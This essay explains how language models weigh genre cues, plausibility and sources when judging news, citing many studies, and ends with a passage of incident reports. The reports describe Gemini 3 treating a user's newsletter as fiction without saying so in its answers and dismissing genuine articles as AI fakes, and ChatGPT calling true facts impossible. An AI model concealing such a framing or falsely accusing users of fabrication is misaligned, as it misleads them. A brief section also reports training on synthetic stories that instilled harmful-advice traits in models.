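# Genre cues versus evidence in how language models judge whether claims are true

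## Genre cues, evidence and how to tell which a model used

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether news reports are true. The answer can depend on how the report is written, how well the event fits what the model learned in training, and who reported it and how they know. Not all of these are evidence of whether the event happened, and in ordinary news they occur together. For example, a satirical website has a mocking style, a name that gives it away and stories about absurd events, so if a model only answers "false", readers can't tell which of these it relied on.

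An invented report, in four versions, separates the parts.

| | Named official | Anonymous source |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | Marit Olsen, the county's chief bridge engineer, said on Tuesday that inspectors had found forty bolts missing from the Veldin bridge and that the county had closed it. | A person familiar with the inspection said on Tuesday that inspectors had found forty bolts missing from the Veldin bridge and that the county had closed it. |
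| Thriller-like | Forty bolts. Gone. Inspectors found the empty holes, the county shut the Veldin bridge, and on Tuesday Marit Olsen, the county's chief bridge engineer, broke the news. | Forty bolts. Gone. Inspectors found the empty holes, the county shut the Veldin bridge, and on Tuesday a person familiar with the inspection broke the news. |

The rows differ only in style, meaning the wording, tone and register that a writer can change while the claims stay the same. A genre cue is a feature that marks what kind of text something is (satire, thriller, gossip, hard news) but doesn't itself support the claim. "Forty bolts. Gone." is both a stylistic choice and a genre cue, but the two don't always overlap. Printing the word "Satire" above the sober version would add a genre cue without changing the style, and clumsy spelling is part of a text's style but doesn't suggest any particular genre.

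The source evidence differs between the columns: who reports the claim, how they know, how reliable they have been, and whether several reports are independent. A reader can call Olsen, who could lose a job over a false statement. The unnamed person may be Olsen or may not exist. If ten newspapers repeat Olsen's statement, they still rely on one engineer, so their reports aren't independent. Plausibility is how well a claim fits what the judge expects of the world before weighing any report of it. It is the same in all four cells, where the claim is plausible because bolts do work loose and counties do shut bridges.

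Fiction also needs a definition, because it is easily confused with falsehood. Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction*, define it as a partly false story that the teller intends the audience to recognise as partly false. A liar wants the audience to believe the story, and someone who makes an honest mistake does not know that it is false. The signs of fiction therefore differ from those of a hoax, and anyone who invented the missing bolts to deceive readers would do well to write the sober version. The signs of fiction also vary with time and place. Exclamation marks were associated with fiction in the nineteenth-century English novel, while storytellers in hunter-gatherer societies often signal fiction by setting events in a distant time.

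Dubourg and colleagues also separate fictionality, the open presentation of a story as invented, from fictiveness, its distance from reality. They argue that fictiveness contributes to fictionality, because a story far enough from reality is implausible as a lie, so audiences take it for fiction. This inference is sensible for stories about dragons but less reliable for news, where the content of a true report about a bizarre event can make it look like fiction, even if the reporter writes it soberly.

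### How a model comes to judge claims

Developers build language models in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one family of models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trains for a shorter period on selected material, much of it mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. This produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The model imitates example answers, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then practises on tasks that earn a reward.

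Fiction is a small part of the web text used to train language models. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format. Creative writing, which includes stories, novel chapters, poems and lyrics, made up 1.9%, compared with 9.0% for news articles and 22.9% for personal blogs. Developers' later choices affect the share of creative writing, and one common "quality" filter nearly triples it, to 5.4%. Books add more fiction. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) cite an investigation in *The Atlantic* which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

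Learning to recognize genres helps a model predict the next word. The text that follows "Forty bolts. Gone." is likely to differ in style from a county press release, so a model that can tell the two apart predicts better. This training doesn't require labels showing which sentences are true. A model can therefore learn facts and genre styles from the same pages, and it may not keep them separate when a user later asks whether a claim is true. Post-training affects the model's answer, sometimes without much change to its internal representations.

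Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the county closed the Veldin bridge last Tuesday and the model's cutoff was a year ago, its training data cannot include the closure. The model can judge the claim only by how plausible the event is and by the text it is given. A web search can supply the missing information, but the model then also has to weigh the style and sources of the pages it finds.

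### When a genre cue is legitimate evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, is easiest to use in terms of odds. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before the new evidence and the likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence occurs with true claims than with false ones. Plausibility belongs in the prior odds. It draws partly on the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that are true, which for strange reports is not easy to find out.

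Suppose a reader sees 1,000 reports in a year. Half come from a county newspaper that always writes soberly and gets 450 of its 500 right. The other half come from a website that writes everything like a thriller and gets 250 right. In total, 700 reports are true and 300 are false, so the prior odds that a report is true are 7 to 3. The thriller style occurs in 250 of the 700 true reports and 250 of the 300 false ones, so its likelihood ratio is (250/700) ÷ (250/300), or 3/7. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 1 for a thriller-like report. The style is good evidence here, even though it has nothing to do with the events reported. If both outlets had been right half the time, the ratio would have been 1 and the style would have provided no evidence.

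Now the reader learns that the report came from the website. The odds should stay at 1 to 1, because the website writes its true and false stories in the same style. A judge who marks the report down once for its style and again for its source multiplies the odds by 3/7 twice and arrives at a 30% chance of truth, even though the website is right half the time. Once the reader knows the source, the style is evidence only if that source uses it at different rates in its true and false reports. For example, if the sober county newspaper printed the thriller version, a reader might reasonably suspect an April Fools' hoax.

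Models do not follow this arithmetic by default. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six openly available models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and stated in the prompt what share of the texts was AI-written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's log-odds would rise by ln 16, or 2.77, on every text. The base models' log-odds shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because their answers had become more extreme in general. Naming the human share first cut one model's shift from 10.65 to 5.61, though the information was the same. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point, not a norm, since a judge may have reasons to discount a stated figure. Those reasons would not justify a shift that depends on which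 percentage comes first.

### Three measuring tools

A swap test changes one feature, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the model's judgment changes. A tester could give a model many reports like the one about the bridge, each in a sober and a thriller-like version with the same official. If the model calls 90% of the sober versions true and 60% of the thriller-like ones, style changed the share judged true by 30 percentage points.

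Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran such a test on sources in *What Counts as Evidence?* One source reports state A and another reports state B, and the researchers swap the sources' track records. The effect is the share of answers for B when B's source has the better record, minus the share when A's source has it. It was 100 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, so the model's choice followed the record completely. It was 0.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, even though that model identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time when asked directly. Asking a model which source is more reliable evidently doesn't show whether it relies on track records when choosing between claims, so the swap is still needed.

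A swap isolates the effect of genre only if the rewrite leaves the claim unchanged. In the table above, "gone" hints at theft slightly more than "missing" does, so if a model judges the thriller version less likely to be true, the cause might be the hint of theft rather than the genre.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who have to pick a faint signal out of noise, divides a judge's performance in two. Sensitivity is how well the judge separates true from false. Criterion is how readily it answers "false". Take H, the share of false reports that the model calls false (hits), and FA, the share of true reports that it calls false (false alarms; some papers say false positives). With z for the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the usual formulas are

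d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where d′ is the sensitivity and c the criterion. One model catches 84% of false reports and wrongly rejects 16% of true ones: its d′ is about 2 and its c is 0. Another catches 93% and wrongly rejects 31%. Its d′ is again about 2, but its c is about −0.5. It is no better at telling the two apart and simply says "false" more readily. A test made up only of false reports would rank the second model higher, and would give full marks to a model that called everything false.

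Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether models know when to act, for instance by calling an outside tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) but opposite faults. Gemma rarely used the tool even where it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, many of them wrongly. They also warn that a criterion computed from yes-or-no labels depends on the test's mix of examples. A model's readiness to say "false" on a set of lurid hoaxes is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat ordinary headlines.

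The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters for genre cues because rewriting a report like a thriller can change either one. If "false" answers rise by a similar amount for true and false reports, the criterion has moved, and we can use the Bayesian calculation above to check whether that shift was justified. If the model has become worse at separating true reports from false ones, its sensitivity has fallen, which makes its judgments less accurate.

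The third tool comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model compares how well a cue predicts the truth (cue validity) with how strongly it moves the judge (cue use). Suppose 55 of 100 thriller-like reports turn out to be false, compared with 45 of 100 sober ones, a difference of 10 percentage points. If a model puts the chance of falsehood at 80% on average for the thriller-like reports and 30% for the sober ones, it is using the style as though the difference were 50 points. A swap test can measure cue use, but measuring cue validity requires real reports whose truth somebody has checked.

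Laubrock found models that read cues in the wrong direction. When judging short chat messages, most of the post-trained models took long words and nouns as signs of an AI author, although the AI messages in that collection had the more verb-heavy style. Whether a cue is valid also depends on the collection. Further training on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved one model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chats. A cue that works on social-media hoaxes therefore can't be assumed to work on a newspaper's feature pages.

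### Four rival explanations

Suppose a model calls the thriller-like, anonymous version false. Four explanations compete, and each calls for its own swap.

| Explanation | What moved the answer | Swap that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The wording itself | Rewrite the sentences; keep the claims, the source and any label |
| Standing of the genre | The kind of text the model takes it for, and how far it trusts that kind | Change the label ("Satire", "Local news"); keep every sentence |
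| Fit with prior knowledge | How expected the event is, or its absence from the training data | Change the event, or move it to before the cutoff; keep the manner of telling and the source |
| Source | Who reports it and on what grounds | Change the name, the access or the track record; keep everything else |

Style and the genre's reputation are the hardest pair to separate, because readers usually work out the genre from the wording. Printing "Local news" above the thriller version helps separate them. If the doubt goes away, the model was probably discounting the claim because it appeared in a thriller. If the doubt remains, the short, breathless sentences are the more likely cause. The test is imperfect, because the label also suggests that a newspaper vouches for the text.

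Fit with prior knowledge is worth checking early because it is easy to test. A tester can give the model only the bare claim that the county has shut the Veldin bridge over forty missing bolts, with no story around it. If the model rejects this too, it may never have reacted to the prose. The causes can also combine. For example, thriller prose might lower a model's trust in an anonymous source but not in a named engineer. Only a design with all four cells of the first table would detect that.

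### Showing that a cue came from fiction

A clean swap test can show that thriller prose lowers a model's trust in a report, but no swap test on a finished model can settle whether it learned this from thrillers during training.

Story-like writing appears throughout the training data. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured features such as conflict and point of view in about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of web pages, news, encyclopedic text, books and social media. The features varied by degree across all of these sources, and first-person accounts on the web often scored high on characters and events. A model could therefore have learned from forum posts or clickbait, without training on any novels, to judge claims in breathless prose as less likely to be true.

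Resemblance to fiction is also weak evidence. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models write 20,000 stories and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". Although these words seem to belong in old-fashioned novels, "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in 2,700 contemporary novels, and it was also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The words were most common in the stories used for post-training, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that word frequencies don't explain the habit at any stage of training, and they can only speculate about the cause.

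Better evidence would come from models that differ only in the fiction they were trained on. Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words, on 2 billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, while novels made up a quarter of the other's text. The second was better at predicting words such as "you", "she" and "could", even inside Wikipedia articles, and worse at some first names. Since only the data differed, the novels caused these changes. Researchers could use the same design to study judgments of truth by running the style swap on both models and checking whether thriller prose lowers belief in a claim more in the one trained on novels. They would also need a third model, trained on true stories told in the same manner, because otherwise the effect could come from storytelling rather than fiction.

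Further training an existing model costs less than training pairs of large models from scratch. *Story Imprinting* (2026) further trained models on short synthetic stories in which one type of character had a distinctive trait, such as giving harmful advice after an insult. The assistant then showed the same trait in ordinary conversation. Stories can therefore change how an assistant behaves, but this does not establish that the novels in ordinary pretraining caused the particular behavior in question.

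Few studies have tested judgments of truth this way. The lighthouse stories suggest looking at post-training as well as at the novels in the training data. This is feasible for at least one family of models, Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. A researcher could run the same swap test on the base model and after each later stage to see when the distrust of thriller prose appears.

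## How often strange reports are true, and how model probabilities treat unusual events

Whether a model is right to doubt a report for sounding like a film plot depends on how often such reports are true. A well-known proverb suggests that they often are. Lord Byron wrote in *Don Juan* (1823) that truth is always strange, "stranger than fiction".

The proverb that truth is stranger than fiction is literally false, because fiction includes impossible things such as dragons. Fiction has also been getting stranger. Dubourg and colleagues had a GPT model rate the characters, events and settings of more than 65,000 works, dating from 2000 BCE to 2020, from 0 to 6. Anything that people of the time believed to be real scored 0 or 1, and inventions scored higher the less plausible or possible they were. Average scores rose steadily and peaked in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. They usually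 gave the model only a work's title, author and date, so its ratings depend on what it had already learned about each work.

The proverb that truth is stranger than fiction makes more sense as Mark Twain explained it in 1897, when he wrote that fiction has to stick to possibilities and truth doesn't. His version applies to realistic stories, which people could mistake for news. A novelist who wants a believable plot leaves out the wild coincidence that a reporter would put in the headline. If Twain was right, strangeness alone is a poor reason to think a report is made up.

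### Hume's test and Price's lottery

The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for doubting such reports in "Of Miracles", a chapter of the book now called *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that we trust witnesses because experience shows that they are usually right. When they report something that goes against experience, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of the world, and a sensible person subtracts the weaker from the stronger. His rule for miracles was to believe the testimony only if its falsehood would be a greater miracle than the event.

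Hume required less evidence for an unfamiliar event than for a miracle, but he still required a lot. He gave the example of an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, though the accounts were true. A chatbot is in a similar position when it reads about an event that happened after its knowledge cutoff.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician who had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, replied to Hume in 1767 that people constantly accept ordinary testimony about very improbable events. Any particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, yet readers believe a newspaper that prints the winning number, even though newspapers make mistakes far more often than any one ticket wins.

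Bayes' rule shows why the readers are right. Suppose a lottery has 100,000 tickets, the newspaper prints the correct number 99% of the time, and every wrong number is equally likely to appear in a misprint. The newspaper reports that ticket 48,213 has won.

prior odds = 1 : 99,999

likelihood ratio = 0.99 ÷ (0.01 ÷ 99,999)

posterior odds = 99 : 1

The 99,999 cancels out because the event was very improbable, but a false report of this particular number was just as improbable, since a misprint could have produced so many others. The reader can therefore trust the number exactly as much as they trust the newspaper in general.

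Now suppose that ticket 48,213 belongs to the editor's cousin, and that whenever the newspaper prints a wrong number, it prints the cousin's. The chance of this false report is now 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is only 99 and the posterior odds are 99 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,010. The newspaper is as accurate as before and the event is just as improbable, but all the false reports now make the same claim.

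Strange news falls somewhere between the two lotteries. Someone who makes an honest mistake about the number of bolts in the Veldin bridge could report any of many wrong numbers, but someone who invents a story to attract attention will choose a striking event, as the dishonest editor chose the cousin's ticket. Price's reply therefore shows that an improbable event doesn't always need extraordinary testimony, but it doesn't justify believing every strange report. To judge one, a reader needs to know how much more often false reports describe strange events than true reports do.

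### Why true news is strange

Strange events happen often in a large population. If something has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to a given person on a given day, it happens about 340 times a day in a country of 340 million people, and any one of those times is enough for a newspaper story.

Editors choose unusual events, and readers choose again when they decide what to click on and share. Suppose 10,000 things happen in a county in a year that its newspaper could report, and 20 of them are strange. If the paper prints all 20 and only 180 of the others, strange events make up 0.2% of what happened but 10% of what its readers see, even if every report is true. Someone who judges plausibility by how often things happen, without allowing for this selection, will doubt too much of the news.

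Language models learn from text that has gone through similar selection. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that web text overrepresents unlikely events and contains a great deal about invented worlds. It isn't obvious how this affects a model, because many true reports of odd events could make it more likely to accept such reports, while many invented ones could teach it to associate oddity with fiction.

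False news goes through the same selection, but people can invent it without waiting for something to happen. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 rumour cascades (an original tweet and its retweets) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the rumours true, false or mixed. False stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted.

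To measure novelty, the researchers compared the topics of rumours that about 5,000 users had passed on with the topics of tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true rumours did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumours expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

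True news is strange compared with everyday life, but the false rumours in this study were even more novel than the true ones. This is evidence against a simple reading of the proverb, and it gives some support to readers who treat novelty as a mild warning sign. However, the study measured novelty by how much a rumour's topic differed from a user's recent reading, not by how improbable the reported event was. A false rumour about an ordinary event could score high if nobody had been discussing the subject.

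### The missing base rate

There seems to be no good estimate of what share of odd-sounding headlines are true. The proportions of true and false items in the available collections reflect how people compiled them.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied 2,448 rumours, of which 490 (20%) were true. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that somebody already doubts, and they have little reason to check an odd story that a news agency has confirmed. The 20% therefore applies to the claims they check, and we can infer little from it about strange news in general.

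Collections that mix satire with odd news have the same problem. *OnionOrNot*, a public dataset, combines about 9,000 headlines from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, with about 15,000 from r/nottheonion, a Reddit forum for real stories that sound like satire. Most of the headlines are true only because the compilers took more from the forum. Such a dataset is useful for testing a model's sensitivity, its ability to distinguish satire from odd news, but it can't show how readily the model should answer "false".

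A proper estimate of how often strange reports are true would start with a random sample of headlines from a defined set of outlets. People would rate how odd each headline sounded before fact-checkers investigated the odd ones. The result would apply only to those outlets, because an odd story from an international news agency and one from an anonymous account have different chances of being true. A single figure for all strange reports would therefore mislead, even if it were measured carefully.

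Suppose 60% of false reports and 20% of true ones read like a plot. The likelihood ratio of this cue is 20/60, or 1/3, and the table shows its effect on 1,000 reports from each of two places.

| | Reliable news agency | Mixed social media feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that a report is true | 9 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| True reports that read like a plot | 180 of 900 | 100 of 500 |
| False reports that read like a plot | 60 of 100 | 300 of 500 |
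| Odds after noticing the cue | 3 : 1 | 1 : 3 |
| Share of plot-like reports that are true | 75% | 25% |

The cue is equally informative in both places. It justifies answering "false" on the feed, but the same answer at the agency would be wrong for three in four plot-like reports. With this likelihood ratio, the cue should change a judgment from "true" to "false" only where fewer than 75% of all reports are true. A model with one fixed reaction to plot-like news will therefore do badly in at least one of these places.

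### How true stories differ from invented ones

The 60% and 20% in the example are made up. Whether a real "reads like a plot" cue could work this well depends on how true stories differ from invented ones, and researchers have used language models to look for such differences.

Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, measured how smoothly stories flow. They used 6,854 short, diary-like stories on 2,788 topics. Paid volunteers online had written about a memorable experience soon after it happened, and some retold it several months later. Other stories were imagined, on the same topics. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, then estimated how predictable each sentence was, once from a summary of the topic alone and once from the summary and the preceding sentences. The researchers called the difference sequentiality:

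sequentiality = [log p(sentence | topic, earlier sentences) − log p(sentence | topic)] ÷ number of tokens

For example, a sentence about catching a bouquet is hard to predict from "my friend's wedding" alone, but much easier after a sentence in which the bride turns her back to the guests. A story has high sequentiality when its earlier sentences make later ones much easier to predict than the topic alone does. Imagined stories scored higher than remembered ones, and retold memories scored higher than fresh ones. Sap and colleagues suggest that people who invent a story rely on shared expectations of how events unfold, whereas people who remember one include details that don't follow from what came before. Memories may move closer to those expectations over time.

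This would fit Twain's explanation well, but the result depends on how the researchers chose the topics. *From Stories to Statistics* (Sunny, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that every topic summary came from a remembered story. A summary of someone's own wedding fits that person's account better than it fits a stranger's invented one, so the invented sentences are harder to predict from the topic, which raises their sequentiality. When Sunny and colleagues drew topics evenly from all kinds of story, the difference shrank substantially.

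Sap and colleagues' own figures point to the same weakness. Sentences in remembered and imagined stories were about equally predictable from the ones before them, and the gap came from the topic half of the formula. A follow-up by Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar (2025), *Context is Enough*, tested both halves against human ratings of 6,483 student essays. Predictability from the preceding sentences matched the cohesion ratings much better than the full formula did. So true and invented stories did not differ on the half that best captures flow. Essays aren't stories, so this doesn't settle the matter, and *Fiction Flows*, by Piper, Hamilton and colleagues, reproduced the original contrast using the original formula.

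A smaller part of the 2022 study tested strangeness more directly. Eight readers marked the events in each of 240 everyday stories as major or minor and as surprising or expected. Remembered stories contained more minor events and more expected events than imagined ones, but the number of surprising events did not differ significantly.

Piper and Zhou (2024) found in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* that published fiction is easy to recognise, though for reasons that have little to do with improbable events. They sorted the words of 2,561 recent books into 40 broad classes of meaning, such as body parts, perception and time. A classifier given only the frequency of each class separated fiction from nonfiction with an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are fiction with the share of all fiction that gets flagged, and 1 is perfect. Another classifier,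 given the words themselves, scored 0.80 from a single sentence and 0.90 from five.

The strongest indicators of fiction were words for perceiving, words for the body and verbs of physical contact. By this measure, "She ran her hand over the empty hole and felt the cold" is more like a novel than "Forty bolts. Gone." But a magazine reporter could write the first sentence about a real inspector, so relying on this cue could mean mistaking vivid reporting of true events for fiction.

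The features that mark a text as fiction also depend on the kind of fiction. Piper and Zhou had GPT-4 write 100 simple stories, and a classifier trained on pages from contemporary books labelled only 67.5% of them as fiction. They then asked for invented stories with many dates, social groups in place of individual characters, and no descriptions of bodies. The same classifier labelled none of these as fiction, while one trained on folk tales labelled 99.5% of them correctly. A hoaxer who avoids novelists' habits could presumably also evade a detector trained on novels.

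Fiction may also have a characteristic kind of plot. In *Biases Of Fiction*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson summarised a writing manual's advice as a list of ways fiction differs from life. Fictional people have more extreme traits and clearer motives, and they fight harder for what they want. Events in fiction depend more on plans and less on chance. Hanson added that stories tend to reward good behaviour more reliably than life does. According to the manual, writers should avoid helpful coincidences, which are common in life but hard for readers to accept in fiction.

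If the list is right, some of the cues that make a report "read like a plot" should make it less believable, and others should make it more believable. A report in which a villain with an obvious motive carries out an elaborate plan deserves some suspicion. A report that depends on a pointless coincidence looks less like fiction, because a novelist would have cut the coincidence. But the list comes from advice to writers, not from a comparison of true and invented events. The story and book studies don't provide a likelihood ratio for news either, since none of them compared true news reports with false ones.

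### Improbable and impossible sentences

The probability that a language model gives a sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives to successive tokens. This probability can be low because the sentence describes an unusual event, but also because its words are rare or don't usually occur together, so it shouldn't be treated as the model's estimate of how likely the event is.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated these possibilities. They gave base models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, which made one sentence possible and the other impossible. In every impossible sentence, a lifeless thing did something only a living being can do. They counted how often a model gave the possible sentence the higher probability, using 154 pairs for each comparison in English and 57 in Mandarin.

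Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with one example of each comparison. The sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the".

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible one rated more probable |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | medication (related to the topic) | 98.1% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 79.4% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79.4% |
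| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31.0% |

In the hardest English comparison, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with scores from 17% to 43%. The models tended to assign a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer doing so, because brakes are more closely related to cars. Larger models did no better. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked ten models of different sizes through training. These models improved on the other comparisons, but none rose above chance on this one.

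This matters for odd news, which often puts people and things where they don't normally belong, such as an explorer handing out parking tickets. A judge that relied on sentence probability would penalise such a report for its unusual combination of words, and might rate a false one higher if it stayed closer to the topic. This is an inference from the experiment, because the researchers didn't ask the models whether anything was true and didn't test assistants that had gone through post-training. They also found that more common words made a sentence more probable, which complicates comparisons between words like "explorer" and "brake". The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so it was far weaker than the leading assistants of 2026.

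Lepori and colleagues found that models contain better information than their sentence probabilities suggest. They studied four kinds of event, illustrated by ways to chill a drink. Using ice is probable, using snow improbable, using fire impossible, and using yesterday inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense.

For any two kinds, the researchers took many matched pairs of sentences and recorded the model's internal activations at the final full stop. Each recording is a long list of numbers, h. They subtracted one list from the other in each pair and averaged the results:

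v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

The average, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations were further along v. This method is a simple probe, a way to read a property from a model's activations. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction they tested. It also worked on misleading pairs from the same set of English sentences Michaelov and colleagues had used, even though sentence probability systematically got those pairs wrong.

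The directions also tracked people's judgments of new sentences. Only 5% of people thought it possible that someone was about to clean a cloud. The predicted figure was 9% using the directions inside Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and 57% using the model's sentence probabilities. For staying awake for five days, 53% of people said it was possible, and the prediction from the directions was 67%.

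The two papers are consistent if we distinguish what a model represents from the probabilities it assigns to text. A sentence's probability depends on topic, word frequency and grammar as well as on whether the event could happen. Lepori and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that the directions affect behaviour. When they added the directions to the activations of two models, the models generally wrote sentences that were stranger in the intended way.

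Even so, the distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last to become clear during training, after easier ones such as probable versus impossible. Recognising impossible events is also only part of judging news, because most hoaxes describe events that could have happened. A model that did it perfectly would still have to decide whether the county really closed the Veldin bridge.

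### Unexpected and incoherent events in stories

News reports are longer than one sentence, so context may explain an event that seems wrong at first. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell an unexpected event from one that contradicts the rest of a story. Most of its 25 pairs of short stories came from earlier research on human readers. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but in one she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and in the other she never worries about her diet.

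The models assigned a lower probability to the cheeseburger when Mary was a vegetarian. Probes trained on their activations at that sentence separated the contradictory stories from the coherent ones with 80% to 92% accuracy, depending on the model. The models' own ratings were much less reliable. Qwen2.5 7B rated the coherent stories 6.63 out of 7 for coherence on average and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes flagged harmless details as problems. One flagged it as odd that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks.

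In a third version, the researchers added an explanation. Mary's friend Joan has overheard a conversation about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes that it was about Mary. The cheeseburger is still surprising after the talk of vegetables, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes could barely separate these explained stories from the contradictory ones, with accuracies of 41% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. de Langis and colleagues conclude that the models may be registering surprise more than contradiction.

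Their figures don't fully support this. If the activations reflected only surprise, probes should easily have separated the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones, in which the cheeseburger is no surprise, but their accuracy was only 43% to 54%. With about 50 stories in each comparison, accuracy would vary by around 7 percentage points through chance alone, so the experiment is too small to show exactly what the probes detected.

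The models also reacted more strongly when an event broke a general expectation, such as rain in a desert, than when it contradicted something the story had established about a character. Human reading times for the two kinds of contradiction were almost the same. This suggests that the models relied more on general knowledge than on the text, which would seriously impair their judgment of strange news. An odd report usually explains why the event happened. For example, it might say that the county closed the Veldin bridge because a contractor removed forty bolts for testing and forgot to put them back. A model that gives such details too little weight could still treat the closure as implausible after reading the explanation.

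## Chatbots that took real news for fiction or a test, 2025–2026

Between November 2025 and April 2026, users caught popular chatbots treating real news as fiction, satire, misinformation or part of a test. People rarely write about a chatbot that accepts an accurate article, so reports of these cases can't show how often the mistake happened. But they include what the models wrote, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning behind an answer, which helps separate the possible causes.

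An early version of ChatGPT, with a knowledge cutoff in 2021, had made the same mistake. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, asked it to fact-check several news items. ChatGPT replied that some articles were too recent for it to evaluate, but it called an ABC evening news broadcast "a fictional news report that you have created". The broadcast included reports of a suspected attack on a doctor and a scare at Newark airport.

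### Gemini 3 and a newsletter (November 2025)

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked it to help edit her text. Gemini produces written reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users a summary. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025) quotes the summaries Blair saw, including one in which Gemini treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

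Blair found several reasons for this in the summaries. The system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) gave the date as 18 November 2025, which Gemini treated as being in the future. The newsletter discussed GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, but Gemini treated it as an imaginary model. Gemini's answer gave Blair ordinary editing suggestions and no hint that it had treated her work as fiction, so checking only the answer would not have revealed the error.

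Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who tried Gemini before the model's release, argued with it about the date. It repeatedly said that it was not yet 2025. He had forgotten to turn on web search, and he thinks his version had an outdated system prompt. When he showed it recent articles and images, it said he had made them with AI, and it listed supposed "dead giveaways" of fakery in genuine Wikipedia entries. Once he turned search on, it looked up the date and agreed with him.

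### A fact-check of accurate sentences (December 2025)

On 8 December 2025 the data journalist G. Elliott Morris asked ChatGPT to fact-check a draft about cable news and American politics. To show how closely the two had merged, Morris wrote in *How cable news fueled the culture war and broke U.S. politics* (2025) that the defence secretary was a former Fox News host, that the deputy director of the FBI used to guest-host Sean Hannity's show, and that Jeanine Pirro was "the U.S. District Attorney for DC".

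The historian Heather Cox Richardson (2025), in *December 9, 2025*, quoted ChatGPT's reply, which listed these three statements among "multiple factual impossibilities" in the article. According to the reply, they would damage the article's credibility "unless signposted as hyperbole, fiction, or satire". ChatGPT thus recommended adding a genre cue to true sentences. A human fact-checker might have corrected Pirro's title, which was US attorney for the District of Columbia, but would have confirmed all three appointments.

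Richardson doesn't report which version of ChatGPT Morris used or whether it searched the web. All three officials took up their posts in 2025, and a version that *Wired* magazine tested a month later had a training cutoff of September 2024. If Morris's version had a similar cutoff, the appointments were both unusual and missing from its training data. His test can't separate these two causes, because both applied to every sentence we know ChatGPT rejected.

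### The capture of Nicolás Maduro (January 2026)

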